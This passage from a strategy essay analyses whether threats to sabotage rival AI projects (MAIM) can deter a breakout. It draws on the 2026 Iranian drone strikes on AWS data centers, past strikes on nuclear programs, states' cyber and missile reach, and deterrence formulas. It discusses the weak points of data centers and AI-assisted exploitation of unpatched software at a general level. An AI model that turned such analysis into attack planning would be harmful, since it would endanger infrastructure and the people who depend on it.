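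Burying a data center doesn't guarantee its safety either. MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) recounts how the United States attacked Iran's Fordo enrichment plant, built deep inside a mountain, with massive bunker-buster bombs in June 2025. Few air forces have such bombs, so a deep site might be safe from most attackers. But an underground data center still needs equipment at the surface to bring power in and get heat out, and an attacker could hit that equipment. Brookings also doubts the value of hardening in general, because reinforced buildings, jamming and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones.

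Dispersal would be quicker, because a government could spread the work across existing data centers. Delaney lists dispersal among the reasons sabotage might fail to stop the United States. The reply is that computing power is currently very centralized, and that China might catch up while the United States was spreading it out.

Training has mostly stayed in one place because the chips have to exchange results after every small step. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced this traffic in *DiLoCo* (2023) by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine what their copies have learned. With eight groups of chips, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The models were tiny by today's standards, though, so the experiment doesn't settle how much efficiency a frontier developer would lose by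 spreading a training run across the country.

An intelligence recursion might be easier to disperse than a training run. Copies of an AI researcher can work in separate buildings and send each other code and results, much as human scientists do. They would still need large clusters for their bigger experiments, but losing one building would not stop the copies in the others.

Dispersal greatly increases the number of targets the slower state has to hit. Suppose the faster state in the worked example spreads its work evenly over five sites and loses a fifth of its speed for each site destroyed. Destroying one site in month 4 would delay the breakout by about two weeks, and destroying three would delay it by three months. To get the eight-month delay it needs, the slower state would have to destroy four of the five sites and keep them out of action for ten months. An attack on that scale would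 look much more like the start of a war than a raid on one building would.

High-altitude nuclear detonations, which top Delaney's list, could damage all five sites at once and set AI development back by years, but a government that ordered them would already be using nuclear weapons.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran. The next day, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones directly hit two of them, in the United Arab Emirates, and that another landed near the third, in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that in some cases water used to fight fires caused further damage. This was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant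 cloud companies, according to the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory firm cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three "availability zones." The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of each other, so if one data center fails, others nearby can take over its work. This protects customers well against a fire or a power cut, but Iran knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region on the same day. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) describes outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. The rest of AWS kept working, so the effects were fairly local, whereas the company's software failures have sometimes disrupted services all over the world.

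AWS became more pessimistic about repairs over time. In the first days it reported progress at its UAE sites but expected a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). On April 30 it said restoring operations would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, it announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (AFP, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). Data that customers had stored only there was lost. The damage in Bahrain extended over several zones, more than AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). AWS said it was replacing the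 infrastructure but gave no date.

The March 1 drones caused only part of this. Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again in April, and Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed a fire at the company's facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain data center (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, 2026). AWS had already moved its customers elsewhere, and the July attack seemed to have no effect on its services.

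After the first strikes, the Fars news agency said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because such centers support "the enemy's military and intelligence activities." The US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. AWS would not comment on the claim, and Fortune could not establish whether the strikes had affected any military computing. Iran described the July attack as revenge for the American bombing of a nuclear plant that Iran was building. The Modern War Institute thinks Iran also wanted to punish important American companies and threaten further attacks. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets.

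Iran did not give stopping an AI project as a reason for these attacks, so they were not maiming attacks in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense. They are still the best evidence available about what explosives do to a data center. Guards, fences and cameras were no use against drones, and one drone did serious damage without hitting the building. A frontier training site has the same kinds of weak points, and its denser racks depend more on cooling.

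The length of the outages is a less reliable guide. AWS had little reason to rebuild quickly while Iran was still firing at Bahrain, and it could serve its customers from other countries. A government in the middle of a breakout would be in much more of a hurry to rebuild, and it would presumably put air defenses around the site first. But it might have more trouble finding replacement hardware. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that computing capacity was scarcer than people realized, and a frontier project would need an enormous number of the most sought-after chips.

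Customers suffered much less than the buildings did because most of them resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. A bank can do this easily because it needs only a small part of a data center. A frontier AI project that lost its main cluster would need another of similar size, and there are few of those. Even a government that took over cloud companies' chips might have to settle for several smaller clusters and work more slowly. If no substitute were available, an outage as long as Amazon's would cause one of the four-month delays in the worked example and possibly most of the eight months the slower state needs.

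### Strikes on nuclear programs

Past attacks on nuclear programs are a useful comparison for attacks on data centers because they were usually meant to delay a determined rival. The first well-known case is Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli jets destroyed in June 1981, before it started running. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later, so the raid became a favorite example of successful prevention.

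The political scientist Dan Reiter challenged this view in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), arguing that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear weapons program and may even have hastened it. Using new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack forced Iraq to switch to uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult route, but also led it to start a secret weapons program. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

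Analysts disagree about how long the attack on Osirak delayed Iraq, because the answer depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. Israel may have gained years if Saddam Hussein was already determined to use the reactor for a bomb, but it may have lost time if he was undecided and the attack convinced him to pursue one.

This second possibility is worrying for a state that attacks AI projects on suspicion. A rival that is already breaking out is presumably going as fast as it can, so an attack can't make it much more determined. But a rival running an ordinary commercial data center might respond to an attack by starting the project the attacker feared.

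The attack on Syria looks much more successful. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials said the following year that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared away the ruins, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Nobody has published evidence that Syria tried to build another. The delay has therefore lasted almost two decades, although the civil war that began in 2011 would probably have disrupted the program anyway.

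Iran is a closer comparison than Syria because a country that leads the world in AI would have many data centers and its own engineers, while Syria had one reactor and depended on foreigners to build it. In a 12-day campaign in June 2025, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that Iran had only just declared. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's program at a few months, MPR News reported, although President Trump said the facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated" and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the program was in ruins (Fortune, 2025).

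Later estimates were closer to the early assessment than to the politicians' claims, and they don't support the idea that the bombing ended the program. The estimates Slattery and colleagues reported imply a setback of only about three months. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), based on the same Reuters reporting, puts the time Iran needed for a weapon before the strikes at three to six months and after them at 9 to 12, a setback of about six months.

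These figures describe how long Iran would need if it tried to build a weapon, and it may not have been trying. In May 2026, almost a year after the strikes, American analysts still thought it would need up to a year to build one, according to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026). Iran had apparently not used the time to get closer. The strikes may therefore have gained more time than the estimates suggest, either because Iran feared another attack or because it had never decided to build a bomb. An AI developer that resumed work the day after a strike would not give its rival this extra time.

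The war of 2026 added almost nothing to the delay, even though Trump started it partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb. Two months of American and Israeli attacks mostly hit conventional military targets, though Israel also struck some nuclear ones. To do significant further damage, the attackers would have had to destroy or remove Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026). The IAEA thought Iran might have enough of it for ten bombs.

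It is too early to say whether Iran has redoubled its efforts as Iraq did, partly because the strikes made Iran harder to monitor. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). As of November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. They had planned to visit the new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 13, 2025, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

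The slower state would probably face the same problem after bombing an AI project. Its rival would throw out any inspectors, tighten security and move the remaining work to less conspicuous buildings. The slower state needs two successful attacks in the worked example, and it would have to plan the second with less information than the first. It could avoid this by hitting every important site at the start, but that would rule out the gradual escalation that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

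### What survives a strike

Model weights closely resemble Iran's uranium stockpile. Both store the results of a great deal of work, and both are fairly easy to hide, though weights are much easier because they can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A strike would therefore destroy a developer's best model only if the developer had neglected to keep a copy elsewhere.

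Knowledge also survives an attack on a data center. The engineers remember which experiments worked, and the code and research notes can be stored as safely as the weights. After the strikes of June 2025, the head of Iran's atomic agency said the agency had prepared in advance and planned to avoid any interruption in its work. An attacker could also try to kill the staff. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in the same campaign, but American analysts thought Iran could still build a weapon within a year.

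Killing scientists might delay an AI project even less once recursive self-improvement had begun, because the AI would then be doing the research. A developer that had saved a copy of the weights could put as many copies of the model back to work as it had chips to run.

An AI project is more vulnerable than a nuclear one in its need for chips. Iran could hope to hide a few thousand centrifuges in a tunnel and slowly enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Recursive self-improvement that needed a gigawatt of computing power could not continue in a tunnel with a hundredth of that, or at least not fast enough to matter. If a strike destroyed most of the chips, the developer would have to find others, perhaps in an ally's data center beyond the attacker's range.

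## Which states can reach which projects

A state's reach is its ability to deliver a cyber or physical attack to a rival's AI project. Reach varies by state, and sabotage can replace equal breakout times only if the slower state has enough of it. The largest nuclear powers could destroy any data center with a nuclear missile, but few rivals would believe a threat to do so at the first sign of a breakout. The slower state therefore needs less destructive ways to attack.

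The table gives rough judgments for six pairs of states. It leaves out agents on the ground, whom any of the attackers might be able to recruit.

| Attacker and target | Cyber reach | Conventional reach | Only nuclear weapons left if hacking fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China against US projects | Strong, especially against utilities | Alaska, Hawaii and part of the West | For most sites in the interior |
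| United States against Chinese projects | Probably strong, but little is public | Most of China, at high risk | No |
| Russia against US projects | Strong | Large parts of the country | No |
| Russia against Chinese projects | Probably strong | Much of China | No |
| North Korea against US projects | Skilled, but best known for theft | None | Yes |
| Iran against US projects | Limited | Sites in the Gulf only | No, because Iran has none |

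### China and the United States

Chinese hackers have already done some of the preparation that an attack would need. Lieutenant General James Adams, who directs the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told Congress in 2026 that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers, had been breaking into the networks of American critical infrastructure since at least 2019. The aim is probably to let China disrupt essential services in a crisis. According to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), China could at least disrupt a natural gas pipeline in the continental United States for days to weeks. That would be a serious problem for a data center whose power station depended on one pipeline, but it is far shorter than the four-month delay that each successful attack causes the rival in the worked example.

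If hacking were not enough, China would find it hard to follow up with missiles. Delaney notes that China doesn't seem able to launch a long-range strike with its DF-41 and DF-5B missiles that the United States would know was non-nuclear, which might make China especially reluctant to try one. But the Department of War lists another missile, the DF-27, as a conventional weapon already in service, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. Erickson (2025) points out in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* that 8,000 kilometers is enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the continental United States.

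Delaney's note is therefore out of date about what China can launch, but the worry behind it still holds. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that the DF-27 might also carry nuclear warheads, and Erickson warns that the United States could misread what an incoming one was carrying.

The DF-27 also can't reach most of the country. A missile fired from northeastern China could hit Seattle, but the 11-gigawatt campus planned in Texas and xAI's Colossus in Memphis are out of range, at least 9,000 kilometers from the nearest Chinese territory. The Department of War thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective only within 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles of the mainland, or about 2,800 to 3,700 kilometers. That estimate is for a regional war, in which China would have to find moving ships and aircraft, so it probably understates the danger to a stationary data center. It still suggests that a missile's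 maximum range may overstate how far away China could strike effectively.

China is also starting to field cruise missiles that could hit Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast, according to the DIA's chart *Golden Dome for America* (2025). Ships and submarines could strike farther inland if they risked coming closer. To attack a site in the middle of the country, though, China would mostly have to choose between agents on the ground and nuclear missiles. Agents might do a lot of damage. In June 2025 Ukraine damaged bombers at bases deep inside Russia with small drones smuggled in by truck, and a data center's cooling equipment is a softer target than an air base.

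Much less is publicly known about American access to Chinese networks. Stuxnet suggests that the United States is capable of patient sabotage, but Arnold thought Chinese labs were probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. The Modern War Institute expects most Chinese and American data centers to be inside their own country's borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

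American forces could probably get through that protection. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia is roughly 500 kilometers from the sea, within range of submarine-launched cruise missiles. China also has fewer large clusters to lose. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The best protection for Chinese data centers is the risk that attacking them would start a war with a nuclear power.

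The United States probably has the greatest reach, but it needs that reach least because it currently leads in AI. Its reach would matter more if an agreement brought China nearly level with it in AI, as Forethought fears Plan A would.

### Russia's motive and its means

Russia has better conventional reach into the United States than China does. The DIA thinks Russia can strike large parts of the country with cruise missiles launched from aircraft, ships, submarines and the ground, and estimates that it has 300 to 600 of them. Adams expects the war in Ukraine to constrain Russia's conventional forces through at least the end of 2026. Russia has also had recent practice at sabotage on the ground. Adams told Congress that saboteurs working for Russian intelligence have been linked to arson, sabotage and assassination plots in Europe since early 2024.

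Chinese projects are even closer to Russia. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia is about 1,100 kilometers from Russian territory. But Russia relies on Chinese trade to withstand sanctions and on Chinese components to build weapons, so China could do Russia great harm in return without using military force.

Delaney may be right that Russia, which can't compete in AI, has more reason to attack than China. But Russia would gain less from a successful attack, because it couldn't use the delay to catch up, as China probably would. Russia might prefer to see China catch up, since it has better relations with China than with the country it attacked, but it would still be at the mercy of whoever finished first.

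A Russian campaign might therefore have to last for years. A few hundred cruise missiles could badly damage a handful of data centers, but a rich country could rebuild them in less than a decade. Sabotage makes more sense for Russia as a way to force the leaders into an agreement that stops them both.

### Data centers abroad

States with neither strong AI nor long-range conventional weapons have few ways to attack a project inside the United States. North Korea has tested missiles that can reach anywhere in the United States, but the DIA estimates that it has 10 or fewer, and they are meant to carry nuclear warheads. Iran has no missile with enough range. Iranian hackers deleted data at an American medical company in March 2026, which Adams called Iran's first destructive cyberattack on a US company since 2014, but they have had only minor, temporary effects on critical infrastructure.

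Such a state can do much more if the project is built near it. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and Adams thinks Iran still has thousands of missiles and attack drones that can reach targets in the region. American companies are also building data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore, and in the Nordic countries, where the Modern War Institute expects Russia to try covert attacks.

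China gains much from this geography too. Johor is within the range at which the Department of War expects Chinese strikes to be effective. Abu Dhabi is about 2,600 kilometers from Kashgar, in western China, and the DF-26 missile can fly at least 3,000. But an attack on either place would also be an attack on the host country. The Modern War Institute finds it difficult to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, and thinks it more likely that China would press the Malaysian government to deny American companies access.

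A host government can stop the chips on its territory without weapons, by cutting off the power or sending in the police. Brookings worries that hosts could use this kind of leverage against the United States in a diplomatic dispute. The United Arab Emirates could therefore be better able to disrupt part of an American project than North Korea is.

Attacks abroad would have little effect on a breakout as long as most of the chips stayed at home. By Bogaart and colleagues' figures, about 18 percent of the computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China. Even if American companies controlled all of it, it would be only a fifth of their total. Losing a fifth of its speed in month 4 would delay the faster state in the worked example by about two weeks. A government planning a breakout would presumably also move the critical work home first. Attacks abroad would matter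 more after a strike at home, when the leader needed spare chips, or if an electricity shortage had pushed much more construction overseas.

### How a lead in AI reduces cyber reach

States can hack a project from any distance, so hacking is the most widely available way to reach one. But hacking increasingly depends on AI, and the leader has better AI for finding and fixing security flaws in its own systems. If the slower state's models can find only the flaws that the leader's models could find six months earlier, a careful leader has had six months to fix them.

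Six months is close to one recent measurement of the gap between leading and trailing models. Barry's October 2026 report for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covered models whose weights anyone can download. The best of them at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. AISI's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

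These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, because they compare open models with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows that treating them as a comparison of countries would be misleading. In general ability, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models in December 2026, while Ergo, an open model from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind. This difference does not mean that the United States was three months behind China.

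The true gap between the states could be smaller, because the Chinese government may have better models than the ones Chinese companies give away. It also has human hackers, stolen passwords and years of access to American networks, which a model's test scores don't measure. But the gap could also be larger, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. A government in the middle of a breakout would keep its best model secret and use it to defend the project.

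Trailing models can still do damage. In Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but that users had not yet received, to build working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The slower state's models therefore don't always have to discover flaws on their own, because published fixes can reveal them.

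This works best against organizations that are slow to update their software. A closely guarded AI project might install a fix within hours, while the power company that supplies it could take months. So the slower state might lose access to the project's computers long before it lost access to the local grid. It would then be left with the sort of attack the Department of War expects to last for days or weeks.

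In the worked example, each attack has an 80 percent chance of success however far behind the slower state is. If the leader's better defenses cut that to 50 percent, the chance of two successes would fall from 64 percent to 25 percent. A wider gap in AI also increases the setback the slower state has to cause. Suppose it needed 24 months to break out instead of 18. It would now have to set its rival back 14 months, which takes four successes, with a joint chance of

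0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

If each attack still had an 80 percent chance, the figure would be 41 percent. A slower state that falls further behind therefore needs its hackers to achieve more while their chance of success falls.

Missiles may become more plentiful as hacking gets harder. Gabbard told a House committee in 2026 that US intelligence expects the missile threat to the American homeland to grow to more than 16,000 missiles by 2035 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). The DIA projects that China and Russia will each have 5,000 land-attack cruise missiles by then. If both trends hold, slower states will be tempted to rely on missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to develop cyberattacks partly to avoid that. Better American missile defenses could eventually remove the missile option too.

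### States that are slow and weak

A state that is slow to build AI and also struggles to reach its rivals' projects gets almost nothing from threatening sabotage. Suppose that, in the worked example, it needs 36 months to break out and each of its attacks has a 50 percent chance of success. It would need seven successful attacks to set its rival back the necessary 26 months, and the chance that seven attempts all worked would be less than 1 percent. Most countries are worse off, since they could not build the system at all.

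A few of them have another kind of leverage, over the chip supply. The Netherlands could stop ASML from exporting its chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could stop exporting chips, but a project could complete a six-month breakout with chips it had already installed.

Weak states might instead rely on a stronger one to threaten sabotage for them, much as American allies rely on US nuclear weapons. In one respect this threat should be more credible than a nuclear guarantee, because a state that sabotages a bid for dominance also protects itself. An American president who defended Berlin with nuclear weapons would have put American cities at risk to protect a foreign one. A coalition making the threat could even include some of the leader's allies, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect to be gravely concerned about a recursion.

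China and Russia would be formidable together, since China has better AI and Russia has better conventional reach into the United States. But they have avoided a formal defense alliance, and the Department of War thinks mutual distrust probably keeps them from cooperating on anything either considers sensitive. They would surely consider access to an American lab's network sensitive, because sharing it could expose it. Iran's experience also gives weaker states little reason to expect help from either country. Iran has strategic agreements with both, but Adams points out that neither agreement has a defense clause, and neither country had given Iran full weapons systems for its war with the United States and Israel.

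A coalition would also need time to agree. In the worked example, two extra months of talks would make the first attack too late. The members could avoid this delay by deciding in advance what evidence would justify an attack and who would carry it out.

Matching the interests of the protector and its client would be harder. Suppose the protector could break out in 13 months and its client in 36. The protector needs to set the leader back by only 3 months, so it could stop after one successful attack. Its client, which needs a delay of 26 months, would then soon face two states with the dangerous system instead of one. The protector could promise not to build the system itself, but its client would be relying on another promise it couldn't enforce.

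## Whether the threat outweighs the prize

A slower state may fail to deter a breakout even if it can see and reach its rival's projects. The faster state will compare what it gets by keeping to the limit with what it would get, on average, by breaking out and risking sabotage. If the prize is big enough, it may attempt a breakout that will probably fail.

### The deterrence inequality

Call the value of a successful breakout to the faster state *V*, and the value of restraint *R*. Restraint means keeping to the limit and enjoying whatever AI the limit allows. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage ends the bid, and count a lost project as zero. The slower state may also do harm beyond the loss of the project, for example by imposing sanctions or bombing military bases. Call that harm *X*. On average, a bid is then worth

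(1 − *q*) × *V* − *q* × *X*

The threat deters the faster state if this is less than *R*, which happens when

*q* > (*V* − *R*) / (*V* + *X*)

In this example, *V* is 100 and *R* is 20. (The numbers here and below are illustrative.) If the slower state threatens only denial, *X* is zero, and sabotage must have more than an 80 percent chance of ending the bid for the threat to deter it. If the slower state also threatens a punishment of 60, a chance above 50 percent is enough.

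In the worked example, the slower state has a 64 percent chance of causing enough delay. If that delay counts as ending the bid, the chance is too low for denial alone to deter a bid, which would be worth 36 on average, compared with 20 for restraint. With the punishment added, the bid would be worth slightly less than zero. Any punishment above 25 would make restraint worth more than the bid.

Deterrence depends on the faster state's own estimate of *q*, which has to include the chance that the slower state attacks at all. If the faster state thought that chance was 70 percent, *q* would fall from 0.64 to about 0.45, and the punishment would have to exceed 78. Leaders who trusted their security too much would put *q* lower still. The slower state's hackers could correct that estimate by revealing their access, but they would probably then lose the access.

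The formula assumes that a state is punished only if its bid fails, since a winner could ignore the punishment. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, similarly argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that a state could block a sabotage attack if it reached superintelligence before its rival struck.

The slower state could avoid this by punishing the faster state at the same time as it attacks the project. The faster state would then suffer the harm whether or not its bid succeeded, and a punishment of 60 would deter it at any *q* above 0.2. But a winner might repair much of the damage with its new AI, so it would probably count the harm as less than 60.

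### The equal-cost objection

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubt that even a credible threat would deter a bid. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting AI development would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack," since the state loses its program either way.

If that is right, *R* is zero, and denial alone can't deter the bid unless sabotage is certain to succeed. A state that will lose its project if it holds back has nothing more to lose by trying, so even a 1 percent chance of the prize is reason enough to try. Punishment can still deter the bid, but a punishment of 60 now requires *q* to be above 62.5 percent, just under the 64 percent in the worked example.

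The objection is convincing if restraint means giving up advanced AI. But MAIM is supposed to cover only projects that could upset the balance of power. A state that kept to this limit could still sell AI services and use AI in medicine. If it lost a breakout project instead, it might also lose billions of dollars' worth of chips. If permitted AI were worth half as much as a successful breakout, *q* would have to exceed only 0.5 for denial alone to be enough.

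Negotiators face a trade-off. A strict limit lengthens breakout times, giving the slower state more time for sabotage, but it also makes restraint less valuable and a breakout more tempting. A pause that required the faster state to delete its best models could therefore make sabotage easier to carry out but less effective as a threat.

The value of restraint also depends on what the faster state expects its rival to do. If it fears that the rival will secretly break out, it could expect keeping to the limit to end in its own defeat, which would make *R* negative. The table shows how much this matters.

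| Faster state's situation | *V* | *R* | *X* | Sabotage chance needed | Is 64% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial alone | 100 | 20 | 0 | Above 80% | No |
| Denial and punishment | 100 | 20 | 60 | Above 50% | Yes |
| Restraint costs the whole program | 100 | 0 | 0 | Impossible | No |
| The same, with punishment | 100 | 0 | 60 | Above 62.5% | Barely |
| Valuable AI remains legal | 100 | 50 | 0 | Above 50% | Yes |
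| Restraint risks defeat, with punishment | 100 | −50 | 60 | Above 94% | No |
| A smaller prize | 50 | 20 | 0 | Above 60% | Barely |

MIRI's David Abecassis points out that the case for MAIM itself describes the stakes as total, which gives each state an extremely strong motive to go first if it fears that its rival will. A state would have less reason for this fear if it could break out a year sooner than its rival and good inspectors were watching the rival. But the fear would be hard to dismiss if the rival had hidden chips.

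### Delay and the drift toward punishment

The discussion so far has assumed that sabotage either ends a state's bid for world domination or fails. Abecassis doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state if it would only delay the bid.

The worked example has this problem. When sabotage succeeds, the faster state still finishes first, with a lead of 6 months instead of 14. Suppose this shorter lead is worth 30 to it. Since restraint is worth only 20, it would break out even if it were certain the sabotage would work. At the 64 percent chance in the example, the slower state would have to threaten a punishment of more than 55 to deter it, up from 25.

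This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from denial toward punishment. The drift matters because Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence, which Abecassis draws on, found that credible threats of denial are often more stable and less likely to escalate than threats of punishment. But threats of denial may be too weak to deter anyone unless they make failure almost certain.

A slower state may not need to deter the breakout, though. It would tolerate a six-month lead, so an attack that cut the lead to six months would protect it, even if its rival still found the breakout worthwhile. But the attack fails about a third of the time in the example and could start a war even when it works, risks that deterrence would avoid.

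Abecassis also considers the counterargument that governments often dislike risk. A government that could have a sure 20 might refuse a gamble worth 36 on average, especially if losing meant wasting an enormous investment or provoking a conflict. Denial might then deter a bid at a lower *q* than the formula requires.

Relying on this would be risky. Abecassis notes that fear or ambition could lead governments to take chances they would normally avoid. Private companies also do most of the work on frontier AI, and a government might let them continue for fear that stepping in would spoil its chance of winning. A breakout could then begin without anyone in government having weighed the risk against the prize.

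### How big the prize is

Deterrence is easier if the prize is smaller, and there are good reasons to think it might be. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others. Many of its benefits would also take years to have much effect, so no single breakthrough would give one country absolute dominance.

Nuclear weapons may also limit what the winner could do. Delaney thinks that even if swarms of tiny explosive drones attacked a rival's missile launchers, some missiles would probably still work, potentially with dozens of warheads. The winner could not simply impose its will on a rival that still had dozens of nuclear warheads.

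If *V* were 50 instead of 100, denial alone would need a *q* above 0.6, which the slower state in the worked example could just reach. With a smaller prize, the slower state would also have less to fear, so it might tolerate a longer lead and not need to threaten sabotage.

The two states could also disagree about how large the prize is. Deterrence would be weakest if the faster state's leaders expected to dominate the world while the slower state's leaders dismissed that idea as science fiction. The faster state would be strongly tempted to break out, and the slower state would have done little to prepare an attack.

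### The reply: threats can help without stopping the bid

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that insists on pursuing superintelligence. They give several arguments, some stronger than others.

One is that sabotage threats can steer the state toward safer methods. Other countries could threaten to attack an intelligence recursion but leave slower, better supervised research alone. The state would then have another way to develop AI, so it would give up less by avoiding the recursion. This is probably the best answer to the equal-cost objection, because it makes restraint more valuable without harsher punishment. But if the slower method also led to superintelligence, the rival would have gained time and perhaps safety from runaway AI, but no lasting protection from domination.

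Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a determined state would have to spend heavily on hardening its project, which would leave it less to spend on research. But hardening also protects the project. Suppose it costs the faster state 10 and cuts each attack's chance of success from 80 to 60 percent. The chance that two attacks both work falls from 64 to 36 percent, and the average value of a bid, without punishment, rises from 36 to 54, so the faster state would willingly pay for hardening.

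The time that hardening takes may matter more than its cost. If the faster state in the worked example started hardening only after it had abandoned the limit, and this delayed its breakout by four months, the slower state would need to set it back by only four months. One successful attack would be enough, and the chance of that would be 60 percent even against the hardened project. The bid would then be worth only 30. The faster state could avoid this delay by hardening its data centers before it broke out, but other countries might notice the construction.

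Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions. Refusing inspections might well be revealing. Hardening alone is weaker evidence, because a state might be protecting itself from criminals or an unprovoked attack. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure to make war less likely. A government that took this advice would look much like one preparing to break out.

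Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected such a strong response. They may be right about most governments, but the equal-cost objection doesn't assume a fanatical government. A government that calmly compared its options could still choose to break out if restraint was worth little and sabotage would only delay the breakout.

### A race in which waiting is no safer

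Three formal models published since December 2025 give very different results on whether a leading state would hold back, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what happens if it does.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is the most pessimistic analysis. In its model, two equally capable states race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays the cost of building it, and wins the prize if the AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

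Suppose that the AI costs 10 to build and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that a catastrophe would cost each state 200. A state that deploys first can expect

0.8 × *V* − 0.2 × 200 − 10

If it waits, its rival deploys instead. It gets none of the prize but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −0.2 × 200, or −40. Because the catastrophe term cancels out, going first is better whenever *V* is above 12.5, even though deployment is worthwhile in itself only if *V* is above 62.5.

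Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region," because a rational state would deploy within it even though it expected to end up worse off than if nobody had. Doubling the harm from the catastrophe would raise the upper end of the region to 112.5 but leave the lower end unchanged, so a bigger shared danger doesn't make either state more careful.

It can even make them less careful. If each state thought its own AI had an 80 percent chance of being safe but its rival's had only 60 percent, it would want to deploy first to protect the world from its rival, even if the prize was worth nothing.

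The model implies that a slower state must threaten its rival with a penalty that applies only if the rival breaks out, because warning of a shared catastrophe won't prevent a breakout. Tan considers a financial version, in which developers deposit money and forfeit it if they deploy AI without an independent safety certificate. Punishment for a breakout would have a similar effect. If whoever deployed first were certain to suffer a punishment of 60, going first would be attractive only if the prize were worth more than 87.5. But Tan warns that a state might accept a large penalty in return for total dominance.

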